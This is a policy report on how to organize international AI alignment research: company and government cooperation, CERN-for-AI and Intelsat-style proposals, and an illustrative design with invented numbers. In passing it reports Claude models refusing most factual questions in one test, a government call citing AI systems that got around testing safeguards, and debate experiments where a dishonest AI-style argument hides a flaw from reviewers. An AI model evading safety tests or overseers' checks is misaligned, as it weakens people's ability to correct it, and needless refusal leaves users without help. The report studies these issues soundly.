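OpenAI's Superalignment team gives outsiders some reason to be cautious about company promises. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Later that month Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its 20 percent.

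The promise did not specify whether the team would get its share at once or over four years, and nobody outside OpenAI could enforce it. This is only one case, and it involves a company's internal team rather than a consortium. But an effort that depends on a company for computing power or model access could ask for amounts and dates in writing and agree in advance on what happens if the company doesn't meet them.

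Rival companies have also tested one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and they published their findings on the same day in August. OpenAI found that two Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse, but rated a third OpenAI model, o3, about as well aligned as its own models or better.

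A competitor has good reason to look for faults that a model's developer would prefer to miss, but it may also exaggerate them. In this exercise, each company chose its own tests and knew its own models better than the other's, so the scores do not support a fair ranking. Still, the exchange needed no joint staff, common budget or shared trade secrets, and other companies could easily copy it. That August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

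By September 2026 the cooperation also included Google DeepMind. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said safety mattered more than getting an antitrust exemption first, and compared the work to aviation companies' cooperation on safety.

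One of their plans is a standards body. According to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), it would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers. The idea came from a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Rivals may find it easier to set common rules than to do research together, as SEMATECH's chipmakers found it easier to agree on standards than to share factory methods. But a standards body needs research to base its rules on, and for alignment much of that research does not exist yet.

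Going ahead without an exemption carries some legal risk. If a court treated a shared decision to slow AI development as an illegal agreement, joint safety research might still be allowed, since American law is more lenient toward joint research. But the ruling could make company lawyers wary of any meeting where researchers from rival companies discuss when a model is too dangerous to train.

Congress has considered some protection for companies that share data, but not much for alignment. Kitson describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let companies share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. A method for detecting deception in a model would not clearly fit any of these categories. In September Kitson thought Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation before the end of the year.

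### Government institutes and a shared report

Governments have cooperated mainly on testing. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formally launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The members included the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. In December 2025 they renamed it, replacing "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science", which better describes their joint work.

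The network had run three joint testing exercises by the summer of 2025. For its launch in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, faithfulness to a supplied text and ability in several languages. They learned that apparently small differences in method could change the results, a useful finding for institutes that hoped to rely on one another's tests.

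Members then translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two models in ten languages. Safeguards varied by language, and so did the reliability of the AI grader compared with human reviewers. The next exercise covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cybersecurity. The participants said they mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, not to measure the models.

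These exercises were mostly production work. The members could divide them by language or type of risk and use openly available models without waiting for a company's permission. Their success suggests that governments can share testing methods, but it is little evidence of whether they could agree on which alignment ideas to fund.

After a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments also sponsored a joint review of the evidence, the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Researchers draft the text, and senior advisers comment on it. About 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD nominate members of a separate panel that gives technical advice. AISI provides the secretariat. The writers have full discretion over the content.

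This differs from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Those governments can weaken a sentence, but they find it harder to disown the summary afterward. Bengio's writers can describe a risk that a government would like to play down, and that government can then ignore what they wrote. Their editions of January 2025 and February 2026 show that about 100 experts can work to a deadline under this arrangement. But reviewing existing research is easier to divide up than doing new research, because each chapter can go to a different group.

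### AI agents and the work of judging results

AI agents may reduce the number of people who have to coordinate. If four researchers with agents can do work that used to take 20, the number of pairs of people falls from 190 to 6. Agents also save human researcher time, which Anthropic's study of agents that repair known alignment failures describes as the limit on progress.

Resolution's founders cite the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 as a sign that automated experimentation has become feasible. Deciding which experiments to run is harder. When the organization launched, its founders thought that AI models were worse at this than the best human researchers, who learn it through long experience and close mentoring, but that models could learn it too.

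If agents do acquire this judgment, a research director will need fewer meetings about which experiment to run next. But developers can train and test it most easily where someone can tell which attempt did better. For many alignment questions there is no clear way to tell, which is why Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to help less with them. Agents could produce a large body of plausible research whose mistakes human reviewers fail to notice.

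The bottleneck would then move from producing results to checking them. Suppose four researchers each spend 20 hours a week checking work, and each result takes two hours to check. Together they can check 40 results a week, which is enough if their agents produce 40. If better agents produce 200, the researchers must either ignore 160 of them or spend only 24 minutes on each, and neither option gives them five times as much reliable knowledge.

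More time may not help if the reviewer can't follow the argument. Irving described experiments at OpenAI in which Beth Barnes had pairs of people debate a physics problem before a judge who did not know the answer. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither side could find. The honest debater might sense that something was wrong but could not say what. A reviewer reading an AI agent's long argument that a model is safe has a similar problem, because failing to find a flaw is weak evidence that there is none.

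Researchers disagree about which kind of work will be easiest to check. Resolution is betting on theory, because a computer can verify a proof, while an experiment may measure the wrong thing. Its founders admit that a proof about a simplified model can never give complete confidence about a real one, and they want theorists and experimenters to check one another's conclusions. Someone still has to choose the definitions, which the founders think may be the hardest part of mathematics.

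David Africa, a researcher at AISI, estimated around April 2026 that well-defined theoretical work would be automated 6 to 12 months later than experiments. AI has since advanced quickly in mathematics, so that gap may already have shrunk. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith expects conceptual work to be the hardest to evaluate, because often the only check is for people to think about it. But he also thinks that agents could first do a lot of experimental work on better ways to evaluate research, which would help people automate the rest.

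Automation will also affect how colleagues talk to one another. Agents work better when they can read a group's discussions and notes. Irving warns that junior researchers will move to private messages when they know executives are reading their channel, and he expects people to react similarly to machines. He wants Resolution's staff to decide deliberately what to put into the system and to be able to hold meetings that no machine records. That would give the agents less information, but people might be more willing to say when they are unsure about an idea.

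## Proposals for a multinational alignment effort, tested against the evidence

Several groups have published designs for an international AI organization, often called a "CERN for AI". Some want governments to build powerful AI systems together because they believe public control would make the systems safer. Others want a joint laboratory that studies how to make AI safe, regardless of who builds it. Only the laboratory would strictly be an alignment effort, but the plans for building AI are more detailed, and a research effort could borrow some of their rules on voting, funding and access.

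### Plans for building AI

*CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposed that Europe build its own advanced AI at a cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. Their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, followed up with a blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*. The institution's founding members would be the EU countries, the other members of the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. National political representatives on the board would set strategy, and the institution's own leaders would run it day to day. Companies could contribute money and advice but would have no control. Countries could also join as partial members, which would pay less, have no vote and see only the less sensitive work.

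About €25 billion would go to data centers. At least a quarter of the spending on computing and staff would go to foundational research, such as understanding what happens inside a model, because the designers expect quick applications to draw money away from it. A quarter of €30 billion is €7.5 billion, more than 200 times the Alignment Project's £27 million, though not all of it would pay for alignment research. Most of the rest would pay for training models, applications and hardware. The money may not be enough to catch up, since an American venture called Stargate announced $100 billion for data centers a week before the blueprint appeared. The Centre for Future Generations replies that progress now depends less on scale.

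Another group of plans is modeled on satellite organizations. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a global communications satellite system. Members' votes depended on how much they used the system. The United States had 60.1 percent at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also required 12.5 percent from other members, so the United States needed some European support. After 60 days without agreement, some of these decisions needed only 8.5 percent, which Canada, Australia and Japan could supply together.

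An American company, COMSAT, managed Intelsat and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the system reached every continent by 1969. The allies had accepted American dominance on the condition that everyone would renegotiate the terms, and from 1973 a new agreement capped the American share of votes at 40 percent. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

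Intelsat shows that governments can jointly own a strategic technology, and that a temporary agreement can get a project started quickly. It is weaker evidence about research, because the United States could have built the system alone, COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the members signed anything, and it was easy to tell whether a satellite worked.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would invest 52 percent of the money, and eight allies, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would together invest 15 percent. Another 10 percent would be set aside for countries that agreed not to train their own frontier models, and other governments and companies could buy the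 remaining 23 percent. The project would hire AI companies to do the work, and members would stop training frontier models outside it.

The United States could win ordinary votes alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founding members. Companies could own shares but not vote, so if they bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only countries' shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percent, just over two thirds. Only the rule about founding members would then restrain it. Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

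The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model would rely on existing companies instead of a new organization. People and governments around the world would buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent for any one foreign country. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. The model would use existing property law, which investors in many countries would have a reason to defend. But shares would bring profits and votes but no right to examine the models, so an alignment effort would still need its own agreement on access.

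Other proposals combine joint development with stricter security. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* proposes merging the work of companies and countries in stages, starting with secure chips and data centers, then joint safety research, and only then training more powerful models. An alignment effort could adopt the early stages without the merger. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together. An international agency would monitor countries' AI rules, and countries that failed its checks could not import advanced chips.

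### A laboratory for safety research

Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, has assessed a CERN-like body that would study safety instead of building its own frontier AI. It would need computing facilities and special access to companies' models and training data. It could then compare models from different companies and supply shared tests, auditing tools and other work that companies have little reason to pay for. States would fund it directly and could govern it as they govern CERN, with one vote each.

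Chatham House gives no budget or list of members for the body, and it raises several doubts. The body would depend on companies for information and learn of their discoveries late. Its researchers would work farther from the people who build the most capable systems. Companies might come to dominate it, and giving it copies of their models could make the models easier to steal. Research on the internal workings of models may avoid some of these problems because it does not always need the newest model.

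| | Purpose | Members | Who decides | Who pays | What members share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European CERN for AI | Building AI, with some foundational research | EU and partner countries | Board of national representatives | EU, governments, some companies | Models and research, by security level |
| Safety laboratory | Safety research | States, not yet specified | Council of member states | Governments | Computing, tests, model access |
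| Intelsat for AGI | Building AI | Nine founding countries, then others | Countries, by size of investment | Governments and other investors | Profits and control over models |
| Open global investment | Building AI | Anyone who buys shares | Shareholders, under the host government's rules | Investors | Profits and shareholder votes |

### Program directors and focused research organizations

The European blueprint would organize research in two ways. Most programs would follow the American defense research agency ARPA, now called DARPA. Such an agency gives a program director a difficult goal and a budget. The director awards grants to outside groups and brings them together, so the agency employs few researchers itself. Programs end after five to seven years. Britain's version, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives new directors three months to develop a plan, which they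 must defend before the agency's leaders and outside experts.

Work that outsiders should not see, such as research on cyberattacks, would go to teams modeled on focused research organizations, which hire people full time to work together on one problem. Such teams also suit work that requires fitting many ideas into one system.

The evidence for both ARPA-style agencies and focused research organizations is thin. The Centre for Future Generations credits ARPA with the forerunner of the internet, GPS and the first weather satellite, but a list of successes doesn't show how often the method works. The Centre thinks bureaucracy later made ARPA much less effective. It considers ARIA, founded in 2023, and its German counterpart, which gained similar freedom that December, too new to judge. It argues for focused research organizations but reports no results from them.

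Funders would also have to tolerate a lot of failure. The blueprint suggests that an institution could justify itself even if only about 10 percent of its programs met their goals. At that rate, an institution running ten programs could easily have no successful programs after seven years, and governments would have to decide whether to renew it.

A quick start does not guarantee quick hiring either. The blueprint recommends the legal form of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, because EuroHPC was running ten months after it was proposed. But European auditors found that it recruited only 21 more people in 2023, for a total of 36, partly because it had too few administrators and the specialists it needed were rare.

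### The case against a central project

Some campaigners for an international treaty think a CERN for AI would be a distraction. They believe the main obstacles to safety are weak enforcement and a lack of political will, not a shortage of research. They think merging the leading companies might help if governments also paused AI development, but they do not expect that to happen. They also argue that a new public AI developer would lag behind the companies, and that a research center with no power over companies would not change their incentives. They would rather governments agree on limits now and then create inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

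This is a strong objection to spending €30 billion on another AI developer. It is weaker against spending on research, because inspectors need to know what to look for. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a November 2026 letter in which the heads of the UK AI Security Institute said there were "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. Without such methods, a treaty could still limit the size of training runs, since inspectors can count chips, but it could not require proof that a model is aligned. Inspection agencies and research laboratories would also compete for the same specialists, whom the EU's AI Office has already had trouble hiring.

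*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* accepts the need for large-scale research but objects to governments setting its goal. It distinguishes top-down projects, such as the Human Genome Project, from projects such as CERN, which scientists start themselves because they need a shared machine. AI safety has no agreed methods or foundational theory, so an official goal could commit the field to the wrong problem. The paper recommends many small collaborations between basic scientists, applied researchers and policy experts, which could gradually merge into a larger effort.

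The Human Brain Project supports this worry, since its leaders chose a goal that much of their field rejected. But waiting for scientists to organize themselves could take a long time, and *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* itself says academics are unlikely to do so at present. Small collaborations also can't build a secure computing facility or negotiate with an AI company on equal terms. The essay accepts that a top-down project could work with the right goal, and cites the UK AI Security Institute as one that leaves room for basic science.

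Critics also fear that a central project would narrow the range of approaches. One large funder can narrow it even if its grantees work separately, because researchers will propose what they think the funder wants. When NIH turned down shotgun sequencing, Venter had to find money elsewhere. The European blueprint would fund several ambitious approaches at once, but one leadership would still choose them. It would be safer to centralize only the services that every approach needs and to keep other sources of funding.

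### What governments have offered

Governments have called for control of AI more often than for joint research. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The text, released in Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), mentions AI systems that had got around testing safeguards. The United States and China did not take part (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia*, 2026). Testing and oversight would create demand for alignment research but would not themselves fund it.

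In November the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) similarly argued for cooperation on the grounds that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. Later that month, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. As the Prime Minister's Office describes it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), countries would agree that people must be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers must report risks and incidents, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must serve the public. Britain would draft standards and offer other countries the help of its AI Security Institute.

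The compact, as announced, contains no joint research fund. The £500 million that Burnham mentioned is British money for testing models and cyber defense. The closest thing to a joint research commitment is in a declaration that 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed in New Delhi in February. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration included a voluntary initiative to pool AI research capabilities.

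### An illustration: 300 researchers in eight countries

This design is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose eight governments fund a five-year alignment effort with 300 researchers. Each researcher costs €400,000 a year, including support staff, for a total of €120 million a year. Computing adds €80 million a year, which brings the five-year total to €1 billion, about a thirtieth of what the European blueprint would spend in three years. Sixty of the researchers work at a central facility. The other 240 work in 30 groups of eight, with each group in one city and five groups in each of six programs.

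The central facility runs the computers, negotiates access to companies' models and maintains a common set of tests. All the groups need these services, and a company is more likely to trust one secure facility than 30 separate ones. The access agreements state which models the effort will receive and by what date, since OpenAI's vague promise of computing power to its Superalignment team proved hard to enforce. The groups choose their own questions, methods and staff. Resolution gives its research directors similar freedom, but in this effort a written charter protects it.

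LIGO's split between a laboratory and an open collaboration is the best evidence for dividing work between a central facility and independent groups, but it is only one case. The NSF surveys linked multi-university projects to weaker coordination, but they show only correlations. Together, LIGO and the surveys give moderate support for central services. The argument for letting groups choose their methods is weaker because it rests mainly on theoretical models. To keep a flaw in the common tests from misleading everyone, each program must also support its main claims with a test that the facility did not write. If groups start renting computers elsewhere or keeping private versions of the tests, the facility is not meeting their needs.

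### Money, votes and the director

The governments pay in cash. They may also contribute a complete tool or dataset, but only if the other groups could carry on without it. This avoids ITER's trouble with design changes that cost one member and benefit another. The evidence for this is a single well-documented case, and in-kind contributions worked for CERN's detectors. One warning sign would be a late contribution that delays another country's group. Another would be governments asking for grants in proportion to what they pay, which would in effect turn the cash into in-kind contributions.

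Voting rules are harder to settle. In this design, ordinary decisions need five of the eight countries, together paying at least half the budget, and the budget itself needs six countries that together pay at least two thirds. Suppose one country pays 40 percent of the budget and the other seven pay about 8.6 percent each. If votes were proportional to funding, the largest country could decide everything with two allies. If each country had one vote, five small members could spend money that mostly came from others. Under the proposed rules, the largest member can block a budget but needs at least four partners to pass anything. Companies may give money but have no vote.

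The evidence for this rule is weak. CERN and Intelsat used very different voting systems, and both lasted for decades. Early Intelsat members made most decisions unanimously, so their formal voting shares may have mattered mainly as a threat. The system is in trouble if the same countries keep losing votes or if a government begins to pay late.

The council approves the six programs and the yearly budget, but does not choose grants. The director assigns computing time and controls a reserve of €20 million a year to pay for changes that help the whole effort but set one group back. If the council spends its meetings discussing individual groups, it has begun to take over the director's job. Dismissing the director requires the votes of six countries. ITER's troubles, Watson's departure from the genome project and LIGO's recovery all suggest that a director needs real authority and protection,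 but none of these cases shows how large the reserve should be.

### Program leads and credit

Each program lead goes through a three-month trial like ARIA's, defends a plan before outside experts and then serves through the fifth year. Leads divide their program's money among its groups but cannot award any to their own former colleagues. The director may replace a lead for misconduct at any time, or for poor leadership after a review in the third year, if an outside panel agrees. A deputy from another institution takes over while the panel looks for a successor. The groups keep their funding for a year after the change, so a new lead cannot immediately remove people who disagree.

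LIGO's change of directors shows that replacing a leader can help when the goal is sound. The matched comparison of Howard Hughes scientists gives moderate support for waiting until at least the third year, but those scientists ran their own laboratories rather than managing other people's grants. The evidence from ARPA is weaker, since it consists mainly of successes that supporters have collected. If all five groups in a program adopt the lead's favorite method within a year, the lead has too much influence.

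The people who did the research sign each paper, and a short statement records who had the idea, wrote the code, ran the experiments and supervised. The effort uses its collective name only for documents that represent everyone, such as a yearly assessment of the evidence. Staff who maintain the tests release numbered versions under their own names, so that other researchers can cite their work. The director's office writes detailed reference letters for anyone who leaves.

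No experiment has compared authorship rules in large collaborations. The design relies on surveys of university promotion policies, which provide more evidence of the problem than of how to fix it, and on accounts from ATLAS and CMS of how hard it is for outsiders to judge their members. Holmstrom's theory of teams also suggests that people will do less when nobody can see their contribution. A bad system would probably hurt the test maintainers first. If they leave faster than other staff, or if junior researchers' names appear only beside routine tasks, the records give them too little credit or the groups give them too little say.

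### Publication and independent checks

Groups would share tools and data within the effort as soon as these are usable, but could keep exploratory ideas to themselves for up to six months. The evidence for this proposal is weak because it comes from a single randomized experiment, the programming contest that compared open and closed sharing.

The effort publishes its results externally by default. A five-person security panel may withhold a result that would help someone steal a model or bypass its safeguards, but it must record a reason and review the decision every six months. Companies may ask for 90 days to fix a fault but cannot stop publication. Developers could train their models to pass any common test questions they had seen, so the facility publishes its methods but only half the questions, and replaces the published half every year.

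Williams's study of Celera's genes is good evidence that secrecy has drawbacks. It provides little evidence about the benefits of keeping dangerous results secret, which nobody has measured in a comparable way. The council should worry if the share of results withheld grows every year, or if results that embarrass a partner company take longer to publish than favorable ones.

The effort spends 5 percent of its budget, or €10 million a year, on checking its own work. The council appoints a review committee that does not report to the director. The committee has access to the original records and reruns a random sample of results. It also pays two groups to work independently on each of the most important questions.

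Random reruns alone would not be enough. Suppose a group falsifies four results, and a rerun always exposes a false one. The committee would have a 34 percent chance of catching at least one of the four if it reran 10 percent of all results, and a 59 percent chance if it reran 20 percent. It also needs a confidential channel for staff, since employees exposed the falsified tests at Halden.

Case histories support these checks better than they support most other parts of the design. The genome project used cross-checks, the Health Effects Institute separates reviewers from the people who choose studies, and ATLAS and CMS confirmed each other's discovery. Halden is an example of what can happen without access to the raw signals. None of these cases provides a measure of how many errors each check prevents. A committee is probably not looking hard enough if it finds nothing wrong in two years,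 and it is not independent in practice if it has to wait months for records.

### Closing failing programs

Six months after a program starts, its lead writes down which results would show that the approach is not working. The review committee keeps this document. In the third year, outside reviewers compare it with the program's findings, and the director may close up to two of the six programs. Researchers in a closed program receive another year of funding, which they can use to publish what failed and why. The remaining money goes to new ideas.

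The limit of two closures reduces the harm from reviewers' mistakes. If only one of the six programs is promising and the reviewers cannot tell which, closing two programs would end the promising one a third of the time, and closing four would end it two thirds of the time. Reviewers with some skill would do better, but alignment researchers agree little on how to judge unfinished work.

The evidence on when to stop is indirect. The tobacco research centers' slow start is a reason not to set an early deadline. The genome project successfully dropped weak centers after two or three years, but it could measure their progress by how much DNA they had sequenced. Google DeepMind's researchers moved away from sparse autoencoders after testing them against a simpler tool, and a lead could write such a comparison into the plan. This evidence doesn't show that three years is the right interval.

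A program that starts in the fourth year has only two years to produce anything, which is too short by the same evidence. The governments therefore decide in the fourth year whether to fund another five, before most results are in. They can, however, check whether the third-year review worked. If every program passed, or if leads rewrote their criteria shortly before the review, the governments have reason to doubt that a second term would close failing programs.
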